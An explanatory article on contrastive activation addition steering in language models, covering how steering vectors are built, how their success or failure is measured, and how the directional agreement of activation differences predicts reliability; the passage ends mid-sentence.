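# Predicting when activation steering will fail from the geometry of positive and negative activations

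## How steering vectors are made from contrasting activations

Activation steering changes a language model's behaviour by adding a fixed vector to its activations, the numbers it computes between input and output. It does not alter the model's weights, as fine-tuning does, or add text to the input, as prompting does. Researchers have used it, for example, to make models refuse requests more or less often and to make them flatter users less. Steering takes little compute and works well for some behaviours, but for others it has no effect or the opposite of the intended one. In a few recent studies, researchers have looked for the reason in the geometry of the activations used to make the vector.

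### Activations, the residual stream and logits

A transformer, the standard design for language models, splits text into tokens (words or pieces of words) and turns each token into a long list of numbers. The list has 4,096 entries in Llama 2 7B Chat, a 2023 model from Meta used in most of the early steering studies. Each of the model's 32 layers in turn combines the list with information from earlier tokens and adds the result back to the list. Researchers call this running sum the residual stream. An activation here means the content of the residual stream at one layer and one token position, which is a point in a 4,096-dimensional space.

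After the last layer, the model multiplies the final activation by a matrix with one row for every token in its vocabulary, which gives each token a number called its logit. The softmax function then turns the logits into probabilities for the next token. These probabilities depend only on the differences between logits. If the logit of "B" exceeds that of "A" by 1, then "B" is about 2.7 times as probable as "A", whatever the logits of the other tokens are.

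### One contrast pair

*Steering Llama 2 via Contrastive Activation Addition* (Panickssery, Gabrieli and colleagues, 2023) introduced contrastive activation addition (CAA), the most widely studied method for making a steering vector. CAA starts with a set of two-option questions about some behaviour. One such set, myopic-reward, tests for a preference for small rewards now over larger ones later. It belongs to the Model-Written Evaluations, a collection that Ethan Perez and colleagues released in 2022. *Understanding Unreliability of Steering Vectors in Language Models* (Braun, 2025) works through a myopic-reward question that offers a choice between (A) 100 dollars after a week and (B) 10 dollars now.

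CAA makes two texts from this one question, called a contrast pair. The positive text shows the target behaviour and ends "Answer: (B", while the negative text ends "Answer: (A". The model processes each text once, and the experimenter stores the activation at the final letter. Braun uses the output of layer 13.

In a model of this type, information flows only from earlier tokens to later ones. The two texts are identical up to the letter, so their activations can first differ there. The activation at the letter can also carry information about the whole question, so it may represent "took the smaller sum now" as well as "wrote a B".

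Subtracting the negative activation from the positive one gives the activation difference for this pair. The subtraction cancels whatever contributes equally to both activations, such as the topic of money and the question format, and Panickssery and colleagues chose the format for that reason. The difference still includes the effect of the answer letter. When the researchers projected the activations onto two dimensions, the points always separated by letter. Separation by behaviour appeared only about a third of the way through the layers, sometimes abruptly. For refusal in Llama 2 7B Chat, it was absent at layer 9 and visible at layer 10.

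### From many pairs to one vector

A single activation difference is therefore a mixture, and CAA deals with this by averaging. For N contrast pairs, with aᵢ⁺ and aᵢ⁻ the positive and negative activations of pair i, the steering vector is

s = (1/N) Σ (aᵢ⁺ − aᵢ⁻).

Tan, Chanin and colleagues (2024), in *Analysing the Generalisation and Reliability of Steering Vectors*, randomised which letter stood for the positive answer so that the vector would not simply encode "B rather than A". Suppose, as a simplification, that each activation difference is b + eᵢt + rᵢ, where b is the part due to the behaviour, t is the part due to writing B instead of A, eᵢ is +1 when B is the positive answer and −1 when A is, and rᵢ is everything else about the pair. If B is the positive answer in half the pairs and A in the other half, the t terms cancel exactly in the average. The average of the rᵢ terms shrinks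 as pairs are added, unless they tend to point in a common direction, in which case that shared part remains in the average along with b.

The number of pairs varies between studies. Panickssery and colleagues used 950 for myopic-reward; Braun used 250. An earlier method, Activation Addition, used a single pair, and the larger sample was meant to reduce noise. In *Understanding (Un)reliability of Steering Vectors in Language Models*, Braun, Eickhoff and colleagues (2025) found that vectors from random samples of 5 to 30 activations varied widely in direction, while those from samples of 200 to 500 were nearly the same (cosine similarity above 0.99, where 1 means an identical direction). A few hundred pairs are therefore enough to get a consistent vector from a dataset, though that vector may not be useful.

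The sum in the formula can be split, because the average of a difference is the difference of the averages:

s = (1/N) Σ aᵢ⁺ − (1/N) Σ aᵢ⁻ = μ⁺ − μ⁻.

Here μ⁺ is the mean of all positive activations and μ⁻ is the mean of all negative ones. The steering vector depends only on these two means, so shuffling the pairs would not change it.

Averaging the differences discards information, as an invented two-dimensional example shows. Take positive activations (4, 1) and (2, 5), and negative activations (1, 0) and (1, 4). Paired in that order, they give the differences (3, 1) and (1, 1), which point roughly the same way. Paired crosswise, they give (3, −3) and (1, 5), which point in very different directions. The mean is (2, 1) both times. The steering vector therefore doesn't show whether the individual differences pointed in a similar direction to it, or how widely the activations scattered around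 their two means. Most attempts to predict whether steering will work use this discarded information.

### Adding the vector at test time

To steer, the experimenter gives the model a new question that played no part in building the vector. The prompt stops at "Answer: (", so that the next token should be the letter. At the chosen layer the activation a becomes

a + λs,

where λ is a multiplier that sets the strength and sign of the push. The remaining layers then run as usual, and the logits of the two letters show whether the impatient answer has become more likely. With λ = 1 the shift is exactly the gap between the class means: it would carry the average negative activation onto the average positive one. A negative λ pushes towards patience.

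Panickssery and colleagues add the steering vector at every token position after the user's prompt, while Tan and colleagues add it only at the last position. Panickssery and colleagues also rescale their vectors to a common length across behaviours, so a multiplier of 1 may not change the activations by the same amount in different papers.

On 50 held-out myopic-reward questions, Panickssery and colleagues measured the average probability that Llama 2 13B Chat gave to the impatient answer. It was 0.49 without steering, 0.66 with λ = 1 and 0.44 with λ = −1. In the smaller 7B model, the averages were 0.75, 0.73 and 0.40. Steering mainly raised the probability in the 13B model, whereas both values of λ lowered it in the 7B model. The 7B model's higher starting probability may have left less room for an increase, but it does not explain the slight decrease with λ = 1.

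The effect also appears in free text. Panickssery and colleagues asked the 7B model whether it would rather have a cupcake in 10 minutes or a double portion in 30. The model chose the early cupcake when they added the myopia vector at twice its normal strength, and chose to wait when they subtracted the vector. Much larger multipliers degrade the quality of the text, so they can't be used to force a result.

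### Why a direction might carry a concept

It is not obvious that one vector, averaged over a few hundred questions, should change the answer to a new question at all. The usual justification is the linear representation hypothesis, the claim that models represent concepts as directions in activation space. *Representation Engineering for Large-Language Models* (2025), a survey of methods that read and edit activations, rests the whole family on it. Elhage, Hume and colleagues (2022), in *Toy Models of Superposition*, state it in terms of features, meaning roughly the properties of the input that a network keeps track of. Each feature j has a direction wⱼ, and an activation is a weighted sum

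a = x₁w₁ + x₂w₂ + …,

where xⱼ is the strength with which feature j is present.

If activations have this form, the difference between the two activations in a contrast pair is also a sum of feature directions, each multiplied by the change in that feature's strength between the two texts. Features with equal strength in both texts cancel. If, on average, only myopia differs between the positive and negative texts, CAA's steering vector is a multiple of the myopia direction. Adding it then raises the strength of myopia and leaves the other strengths unchanged.

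In *A Survey on the Linear Representation Hypothesis*, Lee, Canby and colleagues (2026) separate a strong version of the hypothesis (all features are linear directions) from a weak one (some are). The strong version has known counterexamples. For instance, language models represent the days of the week on a circle, so the step from Monday to Tuesday points in a different direction from the step from Thursday to Friday. The seven steps add up to zero, so averaging them to make a "one day later" vector would give zero. The weak version has plenty of support, but evidence that one feature is linear does not show that another is, so each steering vector needs evidence for its own feature. Lee and colleagues argue that a claim of linearity is testable only once it specifies a model, a layer, a feature and a dataset.

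How well a linear classifier separates a model's activations can depend on which feature it is trained to detect. Lee and colleagues recount a study of a small model trained on records of the board game Othello. Linear classifiers trained on its activations to tell black pieces from white ones were only 62 to 75% accurate, but those trained to tell "my" pieces from "your" pieces reached 99%. Likewise, a behaviour that a person has named and written a dataset about may not quite match the feature the model represents.

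For a steering vector to keep working when the prompts change, its direction must also have the same meaning across the activation space, not only near the training examples. Tan and colleagues point out that a smooth function looks linear over a small enough neighbourhood, so success on prompts that resemble the training data is weak evidence that the vector will work on others.

### Superposition

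A space of 4,096 dimensions has room for only 4,096 mutually perpendicular directions, and a language model plausibly needs many more features than that. Elhage and colleagues showed that training can lead small artificial networks to store more features than they have dimensions, by giving the features directions that overlap a little. They call this superposition. The overlap does little harm when features are sparse, meaning that few are present at a time.

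Garg, Kleinberg and Peng (2026) proved in *How Many Features Can a Language Model Store* that if at most k of m features are present at once, a number of dimensions proportional to k² log m is enough to store all m features and approximately recover each one with a linear readout. Because m appears only inside the logarithm, the number of features can grow exponentially with the number of dimensions.

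Features stored this way interfere with one another. Garg and colleagues describe the readout of feature i by a vector bᵢ, whose inner product with the activation estimates the feature's strength. Feature j disturbs that estimate in proportion to the inner product of bᵢ with wⱼ. Adding λ times the myopia direction therefore shifts the readout of every other feature whose readout vector is not perpendicular to it. In one of Elhage and colleagues' networks, five features share two dimensions and point to the corners of a pentagon. Moving one unit along any of them moves the activation 0.31 units along each neighbouring direction and −0.81 units along each of the other two. Overlaps in a real residual stream should be much smaller, but there are many more of them. Braun mentions that steering a working language model towards positive sentiment also made it refuse harmful requests less often.

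Interference harms even a steering vector that points in exactly the right direction, but the contrast data may also yield the wrong direction. Bhattarai and Alhanai (2026), in *Signatures of Steerability in Activation Space of Language Models*, note that even when a concept has a good linear direction, the direction recovered from a finite set of examples can be contaminated by other factors that occur alongside the concept. This could happen with the myopic-reward data, where the impatient answer is also the one with the smaller reward. If the model has a feature for small quantities, that feature will differ between the two answers in the same way across pairs, so averaging will not remove it.

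### The case for predicting the outcome

At present, people usually find out whether a steering vector works by trying it. Panickssery and colleagues report that computing one takes about five minutes on a single graphics processor. Finding a good layer and multiplier takes more work, and someone has to write and label the test questions. They tested every layer with multipliers of −1 and 1 on 50 held-out questions per behaviour, or 3,200 steered answers per behaviour for the 32-layer 7B model, and then tried a range of multipliers at the best layer. *Scaling laws for activation steering with Llama 2 models and refusal mechanisms* (2025) reports a similar layer sweep for refusal on models of 7, 13 and 70 billion parameters. Within a model, the same layers tend to work well for different behaviours, which saves some of this work, but the sweep doesn't help when a behaviour has no good layer.

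Skipping the test or running it on the wrong prompts is a more serious problem, because a useless steering vector raises no error. Subtracting and averaging the activations produces 4,096 numbers for any set of prompts, and the steered model may still write fluent text. An operator who has added a refusal vector as a safeguard could believe for a long time that it is working, even though it makes refusal less likely on some requests.

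The activations used to make the vector are already available, though, and calculating a statistic from them would take almost no compute. Bhattarai and Alhanai ask whether some function of those activations can predict how well the vector will perform before anyone steers the model.

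## What counts as a steering failure and how it is measured

No single number captures every way steering can fail. Sometimes the vector has no effect at any usable strength. Sometimes it works on average but shifts the model's behaviour the wrong way on many individual prompts, which early studies could miss because they reported averages. At high strength, it may produce the intended behaviour but ruin the text. A vector may also work on prompts like its training examples but fail on different ones.

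Stronger steering does more damage to the text. In *Steering Latent Traits, Not Learned Facts*, Bas and Novak (2025) steered Llama 3.1 8B towards 50 behaviours in free text and had GPT-4.1 grade the answers. As they raised the steering multiplier from 1 to 20, the target trait usually became stronger, peaked at a low or moderate multiplier and then faded. Coherence and relevance fell throughout, to nearly zero. Across all trials, relevance averaged 44 out of 100 with steering, against about 80 when they instead prompted the model to show the behaviour.

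Taimeskhanov, Vaiter and Garreau (2026), in *Towards Understanding Steering Strength*, explain why the logits stop depending on the prompt when λs is far larger than everything else in the residual stream. A transformer rescales its final activation to a standard size before computing the logits, and in this case only the direction of s remains after rescaling. When they steered towards joy at a strength of 200, the most likely next tokens included "happiness", "ecstatic" and "laughter".

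In *Probabilistic Concept-Aware Steering for Trustworthy LLM Inference* (2026), about a quarter of prompts barely responded to steering at standard strengths. A multiplier of 8 almost always moved their logits, but the generated text was often incoherent or off-topic.

### Logit differences, reversals and slopes

Most of the work on predicting steering uses two-option questions, because the outcome is then a single number. For a prompt x with positive answer y⁺ and negative answer y⁻, Tan and colleagues use the logit difference

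m(x) = logit(y⁺) − logit(y⁻).

m is the log-odds of the positive answer over the negative one, so the two are equally likely when m = 0. Panickssery and colleagues reported probabilities, which rank prompts in the same order but change less near 0 and 1 for the same change in m. If the model chooses between only two answers, raising the probability from 0.50 to 0.73 or from 0.95 to 0.98 increases m by about 1.

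The logit difference ignores every token except the two option letters. Tan and colleagues found that these letters consistently had the highest logits on their questions, so ignoring the other tokens lost little information. This may no longer hold at very high steering strengths, where m could look excellent even if the model has stopped answering with either letter.

Braun and colleagues measure the effect of steering on one prompt by the change

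Δm(x) = m_steered(x) − m_unsteered(x).

A prompt is anti-steerable if this change is negative, and the anti-steerable fraction is the share of test prompts for which that happens. Here is an invented case with six prompts:

| Prompt | m unsteered | m steered | Δm |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | −1.0 | 1.4 | +2.4 |
| 2 | −3.0 | −1.2 | +1.8 |
| 3 | 0.5 | 2.0 | +1.5 |
| 4 | −0.4 | 0.5 | +0.9 |
| 5 | 2.0 | 1.4 | −0.6 |
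| 6 | 0.7 | −0.5 | −1.2 |

The mean change is +0.8, but a third of the prompts moved in the wrong direction. Counting answers would also hide this, because the model prefers the positive answer on three prompts before steering and on four after. Prompts 5 and 6 are both anti-steerable, but steering changed only the answer to prompt 6, from positive to negative. The anti-steerable fraction counts both equally and would also count a change of −0.01, so the size of the effect should be reported with it.

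Both numbers describe a single strength. To summarise a range of strengths, Tan and colleagues set λ to −1.5, −1, −0.5, 0, 0.5, 1 and 1.5, average m over the test prompts at each value, and fit a straight line by least squares. They call the slope of the line steerability. For these seven multipliers it works out as

S = (1/7) Σ λ m̄(λ),

where m̄(λ) is the mean logit difference at multiplier λ. The same calculation for one prompt gives a per-prompt steerability, and the average of the per-prompt slopes is S.

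The term for λ = 0 drops out of the sum, so the slope compares positive steering with negative steering and ignores the unsteered model's behaviour. The slope can therefore be positive even when positive steering reduces the target behaviour. Panickssery and colleagues' myopic-reward vector made the 7B model slightly less impatient at λ = 1 and much less impatient at λ = −1, but a line through the average probabilities at −1, 0 and 1 slopes upwards by about 0.17 per unit of λ.

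Tan and colleagues call a prompt anti-steerable when its slope is negative, and Braun and colleagues when Δm is negative at λ = 1, so the two groups' reversal rates are not quite the same quantity. Braun and colleagues also use "steerability" more loosely, to cover both effect size and reliability. For single passages of free text, some researchers instead sort results into under-steer, success and over-steer.

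### Why one vector moves prompts in opposite directions

A little calculus explains how reversals arise. Fix a prompt x, let a be its activation at the steered layer, and treat the logit difference as a function of that activation. Steering changes it from m(a) to m(a + λs). For small λ, the chain rule gives

Δm(x) ≈ λ g(x)·s,

where g(x) is the gradient of m with respect to a: a vector whose entries are the rates at which m changes as each entry of a changes. If the experimenter adds s at several token positions, the gradients at those positions add up. Zhang and Wang (2026), in *When Attribution Patching Lies*, give the general formula for any change to an activation, which researchers use to estimate the effect of swapping one part of a model's computation without rerunning the model.

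The dot product of the gradient g(x) and the steering vector s equals |g(x)| |s| cos θ, where θ is the angle between them. When θ is more than 90 degrees, the dot product is negative, so a positive λ lowers m. For example, with s = (2, 1) and λ = 1, a prompt with gradient (0.5, 0.2) has Δm ≈ 1.2, while a prompt with gradient (0.3, −0.9) has Δm ≈ −0.3. The slope S averaged over prompts is roughly the dot product of s with the mean gradient, so S can be positive even when the dot product is negative for many prompts.

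The slope also grows in proportion to the length of s, so comparisons between behaviours depend on whether the experimenter rescaled the vectors, as Panickssery and colleagues did. Without rescaling, a dataset whose activation differences partly cancel gives a shorter steering vector, which steers more weakly at λ = 1.

The gradient depends on everything the model does after the steered layer. Let J be the matrix that describes how the final activation responds to small changes in a, and let u⁺ and u⁻ be the rows of the output matrix for the two answers. Then

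g(x)·s = (u⁺ − u⁻)·(Js).

The later layers turn s into a change Js in the final activation, and the output matrix turns that into a change in the logit difference. J varies from prompt to prompt because attention and the other non-linear operations depend on the activations they receive. We can compute s and the positions of the activations at one layer from the contrast data, but not J. In principle, steering could therefore have different effects on two datasets that look identical at layer 13.

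A strict version of the linear representation hypothesis does not allow this variation. *Belief Dynamics Reveal the Dual Nature of In-Context Learning and Activation Steering* (2025) assumes that one fixed linear classifier determines a concept's probability. Steering then shifts the concept's log-odds by a constant times λ, with the same constant for every input. If answers also followed the concept equally closely on every prompt, either all prompts would reverse or none would. If only some reverse, at least one of these assumptions is false.

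The first-order formula leaves out the next term in the expansion, ½λ² sᵀHs, where H is the matrix of second derivatives of m. This term grows with the square of the strength, and once it is about as large as the linear term, the estimate can have the wrong sign. For example, if Δm = 0.5λ − 0.6λ², the change is −0.1 at λ = 1 and −1.1 at λ = −1, the same lopsided pattern as in the 7B model's answers about small early rewards. Zhang and Wang found, in models from five families, that the error comes mostly from non-linearities later in the network, not at the place where the activation changes. They tested swaps of individual components rather than steering vectors, so their error sizes may not carry over to CAA.

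### Variation across prompts and datasets

Tan and colleagues were the first to analyse steerability prompt by prompt. They made CAA vectors for 40 datasets, mostly from the Model-Written Evaluations, and tested them on Llama 2 7B Chat and Alibaba's Qwen 1.5 14B Chat. Slopes varied widely within every dataset, with some below zero. In several datasets, nearly half the prompts were anti-steerable. For corrigible-neutral-HHH, which asks whether the model would accept a new goal no better or worse than its current one, the slopes bunched around a high median. For myopic-reward, they formed two separate clusters.

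Part of the spread arose simply because models were easier to steer towards the positive answer when it was a particular letter, or when it was "Yes" rather than "No". Tan and colleagues named this steerability bias. It differs from an ordinary bias towards one option, which raises that option's logit with or without steering and so cancels out of Δm. The letter that was easier to steer towards was B for corrigible-neutral-HHH and A for a dataset on whether the model identifies itself as a language model.

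The bias appeared even though the researchers had balanced the letters in the training data. The first-order account suggests how this could happen. Suppose that, per unit of λ, the vector raises m by β through the behaviour and also raises the logit of "B" relative to "A" by τ. The total effect is β + τ on prompts where B is the positive answer and β − τ on prompts where A is. If β = 0.5 and τ = 0.8, the effects are 1.3 and −0.3. The average is 0.5, but the effect is reversed on half the prompts, and the slopes form two clusters. Balancing the data can remove the letter from s, but the later layers may still respond to s by raising the logit of one letter relative to the other.

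The letter and the yes/no wording explained much of the variance in steerability in some datasets, but left most of it unexplained in others.

Steering may also fail because the layer was badly chosen. Tan and colleagues repeated their layer search on the worst datasets and nearly always found the same best layer as before, so layer choice doesn't seem to explain why whole datasets fail, though it may explain failures on individual prompts. *Where to Steer* (Gadgil, Lin and Lee, 2026) used 13 of the datasets and the same two models, and picked the best layer separately for each prompt. Average steerability was 55% higher than with one fixed layer in Llama and 86% higher in Qwen. Some of that gain is automatic, since the best of 32 or 40 layers can't do worse than a fixed one. But a small network trained to choose the layer from the prompt also beat the fixed layer on held-out questions, so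 the differences between prompts are partly predictable.

Datasets that steered well in Llama also tended to steer well in Qwen. The rank correlation was 0.77, where 1 would mean an identical ordering. Tan and colleagues concluded that steerability is mostly a property of the dataset rather than of the model. This doesn't show that it is a property of the behaviour being steered, because both models answered the same machine-written questions, and a badly written set could steer poorly in any model.

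The same study tested prompts unlike the training ones by inserting sentences such as "You believe you are being watched by humans" into the system or user message, to encourage or discourage the behaviour. Steerability was lower on average, particularly in Qwen, but datasets that had steered well tended to remain steerable (rank correlations of 0.89 for Llama and 0.69 for Qwen). The agreement between the two models' orderings of the datasets fell to 0.59. Vectors transferred somewhat better when the unsteered model behaved similarly in the old and new settings. This is a problem in practice, because people usually want steering to produce behaviour that the model would not show by itself.

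### A common test bed and its failure rates

Braun and colleagues studied why datasets differ so much. They tested Llama 2 7B Chat on 36 multiple-choice datasets from the Model-Written Evaluations, each with 1,000 questions. For each dataset, they built a CAA vector from 250 contrast pairs at layer 13, added it at λ = 1, and measured Δm on 500 other questions. Their correlations between geometry and steering success come from this setup.

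About a third of all test prompts moved the wrong way. The fraction ranged from 3% in the best dataset to 50% in the worst, the rate expected if the vector's effect had a random sign on each prompt. Braun reports a mean change of 2.1 to 3.2 in the six most steerable datasets, depending on the kind of training prompt, which multiplies the odds of the positive answer by roughly 8 to 25. Even in these datasets, 9.5% to 22.5% of prompts moved the wrong way. In the six least steerable datasets, about half did, and the mean change was negative with some kinds of training prompt.

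The study compared seven kinds of training prompt. The standard kind is the question with the answer letter attached; the others add an instruction, five worked examples or both, with or without the letter. None was clearly best, and under each kind the effect of steering was reversed on between 29% and 43% of test prompts. The different kinds of prompt produced quite different vectors for the same behaviour, with cosine similarities from 0.07 to 0.86. Yet a dataset that steered well with one kind of prompt generally steered well with the others.

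Individual test prompts were less consistent. A question that responded well to one vector could respond badly to another made for the same behaviour, and for some pairs of prompt types the per-question effects were negatively correlated. The test questions had the same format throughout, so to first order each question's gradient g(x) stayed the same while s changed. A reversal therefore depends on both the prompt and the vector, and the third of questions that reverse in a dataset need not be the same for every vector.

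### Reliability across models

One model from 2023 and one question format are limited evidence. *Steering off Course* (Da Silva, Sethuraman and colleagues, 2025) is the broadest check across models, though it uses other steering methods. It tested up to 36 models from 14 families, with 1.5 to 70 billion parameters. Two of its methods compress worked examples of a task into a vector. A function vector is a sum of average outputs from selected attention heads (the parts of a layer that bring in information from other tokens), and the experimenter adds it to the residual stream. A task vector is an activation from a prompt with worked examples, and it replaces the activation at the same layer of a new prompt.

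Da Silva and colleagues used simple tasks with definite answers, such as giving a word's antonym, naming a country's capital or translating a word. They first measured each model's accuracy with five examples in the prompt, then removed the examples, inserted the vector and measured how much of that accuracy returned. The table gives the percentage of model-task combinations that reached each level, using the best layer for each combination.

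| Method | At least 50% recovered | At least 75% | At least 90% | All of it |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Function vector, default settings | 47 | 37 | 20 | 12 |
| Function vector, after a search over heads and strength | 76 | 68 | 52 | 28 |
| Task vector | 69 | 54 | 35 | 16 |

Even with an extensive search, function vectors reached less than half the five-example accuracy in about a quarter of the combinations. In some models, steering did not work at any layer. Where it did work, the best layer varied widely between models and tasks. Differences in architecture, such as the number of layers or heads, did not explain which models failed.

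These results appear to conflict with the finding that steerability is mostly a property of the dataset. Both could be true, because a rank correlation compares only the order of the datasets. Two models could agree on which datasets are easiest to steer even if one model steers poorly on all of them. But Da Silva and colleagues found almost no pattern in where function vectors worked, apart from frequent failures when translating out of English. Their methods and tasks differ too much from CAA on multiple-choice questions for either study to refute the other. Still, a failure rate measured on Llama 2 7B Chat is weak evidence about another model.

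## Agreement among the activation differences

If the activation differences in a dataset point in many directions, their mean can't point in nearly the same direction as all of them. Braun and colleagues measured how closely the differences align with their mean, and found that this alignment predicts fairly well which datasets will produce effective steering vectors. The measure is simple to compute but easy to misread, especially with few contrast pairs or when comparing different kinds of training prompt.

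### Two measures of agreement

Write dᵢ = aᵢ⁺ − aᵢ⁻ for the activation difference of contrast pair i. Braun and colleagues take the cosine similarity between each difference and the steering vector, and average it over the N pairs:

A = (1/N) Σ dᵢ·s / (|dᵢ| |s|).

This is the directional agreement of the dataset. It equals 1 if every difference points exactly along s, and falls towards 0 as the differences scatter. The cosine ignores length, so long and short differences count equally once s is fixed.

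The mean pairwise cosine, P, compares the differences with one another, without using the steering vector. It is the average cosine between dᵢ and dⱼ over all i ≠ j.

The two measures are closely related. Let uᵢ be dᵢ rescaled to length 1, and let ū be the average of the uᵢ. If all the differences have the same length, s points in the same direction as ū, so the cosine between dᵢ and s is uᵢ·ū/|ū|. Averaging over i gives

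A = ū·ū/|ū| = |ū|.

Directional agreement is then simply the length of the average unit vector. Squaring that length gives a sum over all combinations of i and j, divided by N². Each of the N terms with i = j equals 1, and the other N(N − 1) terms have mean P. Therefore

A² = 1/N + (1 − 1/N)P.

With hundreds of pairs, the 1/N terms hardly matter unless P is close to zero, so A is roughly the square root of P. For example, an agreement of 0.5 corresponds to a mean pairwise cosine of about 0.25. If the differences vary in length, the longer ones have more influence on s, and A can be somewhat smaller than |ū|. The formula is still a good approximation when the lengths are similar.

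Both measures depend on how the activations are paired, although the steering vector does not. In the earlier two-dimensional example, both pairings give the same steering vector, but the agreement is 0.97 for the first pairing and 0.47 for the crosswise one. Comparing agreement between datasets therefore makes sense only if their activations are paired in the same way, for instance by always attaching two answers to one question.

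### Cancellation

Averaging keeps what the differences share and cancels what they don't. Take two differences of length 1, one pointing 60 degrees above the horizontal axis and the other 60 degrees below it. Each has a horizontal part of 0.5, which survives. The vertical parts are 0.87 and −0.87, which cancel. The average has length 0.5, and each difference has a cosine of 0.5 with it. Adding a third difference changes the result a great deal, depending on where it points:

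| Angles of the differences | Mean pairwise cosine | Length of the average |
|---|---|---|
| 60°, −60° | −0.50 | 0.50 |
| 60°, −60°, 0° | 0.17 | 0.67 |
| 60°, −60°, 180° | −0.50 | 0 |

In the last row there is no steering vector at all, though every difference is as long as before.

In real data, agreement can be low even when the model represents the behaviour consistently. In the earlier simplified account, each activation difference is b + eᵢt + rᵢ, where b is due to the behaviour and is the same for every pair, eᵢt is due to the answer letter, and rᵢ is the remainder. Suppose these parts are perpendicular and have lengths 1, 2 and 2, the remainders are also perpendicular to one another, and the dataset is large. If the positive answer is B half the time, the letter part cancels and the steering vector is close to b. Each difference has length 3, so the agreement is about 1/3.

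Now suppose the positive answer is always B. The letter part no longer cancels, so the steering vector becomes b + t and the agreement rises to √5/3, or about 0.75. The agreement has more than doubled even though the data are worse. High agreement shows that the differences share something, which may or may not be the target behaviour. Tan and colleagues had already concluded that a steering vector often does not match the intended concept, and may work only with the help of spurious features of the prompt.

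An average can also hide a minority of pairs whose differences oppose the steering vector. The agreement is 0.8 if 90% of the differences point along the steering vector and 10% point the opposite way, but it is also 0.8 if every difference lies 37 degrees from the vector. The mean pairwise cosine does not distinguish these cases either, so Braun plots the whole distribution of cosines and also reports the mean.

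### The bias in small samples

If n differences are mutually perpendicular, P is zero and they have no direction in common. The formula still gives A = 1/√n, because each difference is part of the mean it is compared with. This value is 0.06 for 250 pairs, which is small enough to ignore in most datasets, but 0.32 for 10 pairs.

Two random directions in a 4,096-dimensional space are typically almost perpendicular, with a cosine within a few hundredths of zero, so 10 random vectors would have an agreement of about 0.32. That is about the average agreement for the datasets Braun and colleagues studied, which had 250 pairs each.

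The bias also narrows the gap between good and bad datasets. Two datasets with agreements of 0.48 and 0.19 at 250 pairs would have agreements of about 0.55 and 0.36 at 10 pairs. Someone who measured agreement on a handful of contrast pairs for a new behaviour and compared it with published values would be far too optimistic.

Neuroscientists meet the same problem when they measure how consistently a neuron fires at one phase of a brain rhythm. They treat the phase of each spike as a unit vector and use the length of the average. *Impaired recruitment of dopamine neurons during working memory in mice* notes that this length comes out too high, by an amount that depends strongly on the number of spikes. For one comparison between two phases of a task, its researchers kept only cells with at least 50 spikes in both and then used equal numbers of spikes. *Ripples reflect a spectrum of synchronous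 spiking activity* uses the mean pairwise cosine instead, leaving out each vector's product with itself. *Quantifying Neural Oscillatory Synchronization* gives a correction for the squared length, which in the notation used here is

P = (N A² − 1)/(N − 1).

For 10 perpendicular differences, this correctly gives zero. The same correction works for activation differences of similar length.

Another option is to build the steering vector from some pairs and measure its cosine with the differences from others. If the differences are unrelated, the average cosine is then about zero. But with few pairs, this method underestimates agreement because the steering vector is noisy. A dataset with an agreement of 0.48 would score about 0.41 if the vector came from 10 pairs.

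The bias remains even when steering is tested on held-out questions. Bhattarai and Alhanai, for example, test steering on half of each dataset but compute agreement on the other half, which they also use to build the vector.

### Agreement and steering across datasets

Braun and colleagues computed agreement from the training pairs of each of their 36 datasets and compared it with how well steering worked on the test questions. The table sorts the datasets into groups of six, from the most to the least steerable. The last two columns are calculated from the agreement, assuming all differences in a dataset have equal length.

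| Steerability rank | Mean agreement (A) | Implied pairwise cosine (P) | 1/A |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1–6 | 0.48 | 0.23 | 2.1 |
| 7–12 | 0.42 | 0.17 | 2.4 |
| 13–18 | 0.34 | 0.11 | 2.9 |
| 19–24 | 0.29 | 0.08 | 3.4 |
| 25–30 | 0.26 | 0.06 | 3.8 |
| 31–36 | 0.19 | 0.03 | 5.3 |

Even in the most steerable group, the differences point in widely different directions. A cosine of 0.48 means an angle of 61 degrees from the steering vector, and two differences from the same dataset are typically about 77 degrees apart. In the least steerable group, two differences are almost perpendicular.

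Across the 36 datasets, agreement had a rank correlation of 0.76 with the mean change in the logit difference and −0.78 with the fraction of anti-steerable prompts. Braun also found a significant correlation with the steerability rank, which is based on the slope over seven multipliers. Bhattarai and Alhanai later found similar correlations with steerability in six newer models.

These correlations are strong for such a simple statistic, but 36 datasets are too few to estimate them very precisely. The 95% confidence interval for the correlation of 0.76 is roughly 0.57 to 0.87. Five of the datasets cover the same subject, the model's awareness of what it is, so there are fewer than 36 independent cases.

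Part of the correlation with the mean change is automatic, because differences that partly cancel give a shorter steering vector. If two datasets had equally long differences but agreements of 0.48 and 0.19, the first steering vector would be 2.5 times as long as the second and have about 2.5 times the effect, even if both directions were equally good.

The actual gap was bigger. With the standard training prompts, the mean change was 2.74 in the six most steerable datasets and 0.29 in the six least steerable, a ratio of more than nine. More importantly, the vector's length does not affect the sign of the first-order change, g(x)·s. The correlation with the anti-steerable fraction is therefore better evidence that agreement is related to the quality of the direction.

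### How quickly the steering vector settles

Braun also asked how many contrast pairs each dataset needs for a stable steering vector. For each dataset he built a reference vector from 500 pairs, then drew random subsets of 15 to 150 pairs, 25 times at each size, and measured the cosine between each subset's vector and the reference. For most datasets the cosine exceeded 0.9 with 100 pairs and 0.95 with 150, so he used 250 pairs by default. When he repeated the experiment with 10 to 100 pairs, the vectors for more steerable datasets generally stabilised with fewer pairs.

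This follows from the same algebra. Let Aₙ be the agreement measured within a subset of n pairs and A_N the agreement in the full set. Over many random draws, the average of the subset vectors is the full vector, so their expected dot product (using unit-length differences) is A_N². Dividing by the two lengths, Aₙ and A_N, gives approximately

cos(sₙ, s_N) ≈ A_N/Aₙ.

So the small-sample inflation of agreement also measures how far the steering vector still is from its final direction. With the group averages in the table, the formula gives a cosine of about 0.87 at 10 pairs for the most steerable datasets and 0.51 for the least steerable. At 100 pairs it gives 0.99 and 0.90, in line with Braun's curves.

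Fast convergence is therefore not independent evidence that a dataset will steer well. Adding more pairs makes the estimate of the mean more accurate, but it doesn't fix low agreement, because the individual differences stay just as scattered.

### The lengths of the differences

A steering vector makes the same shift on every prompt, so the shifts that different prompts need should be similar in length as well as direction. If the lengths differed, a single multiplier would overshoot on some prompts and undershoot on others. Braun therefore examined the lengths of 500 activation differences per dataset.

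Within each dataset, the lengths of the activation differences had a roughly symmetric distribution with one peak. The more steerable datasets had somewhat longer differences and a wider spread of lengths. But after Braun divided each length by its dataset's mean, the distributions looked much the same for steerable and unsteerable datasets. He concluded that inconsistent length does not make steering unreliable, and in his thesis defence he listed the lengths as not predictive.

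Dividing by the length of the steering vector instead did separate the datasets. The ratio

M = (mean of |dᵢ|)/|s|

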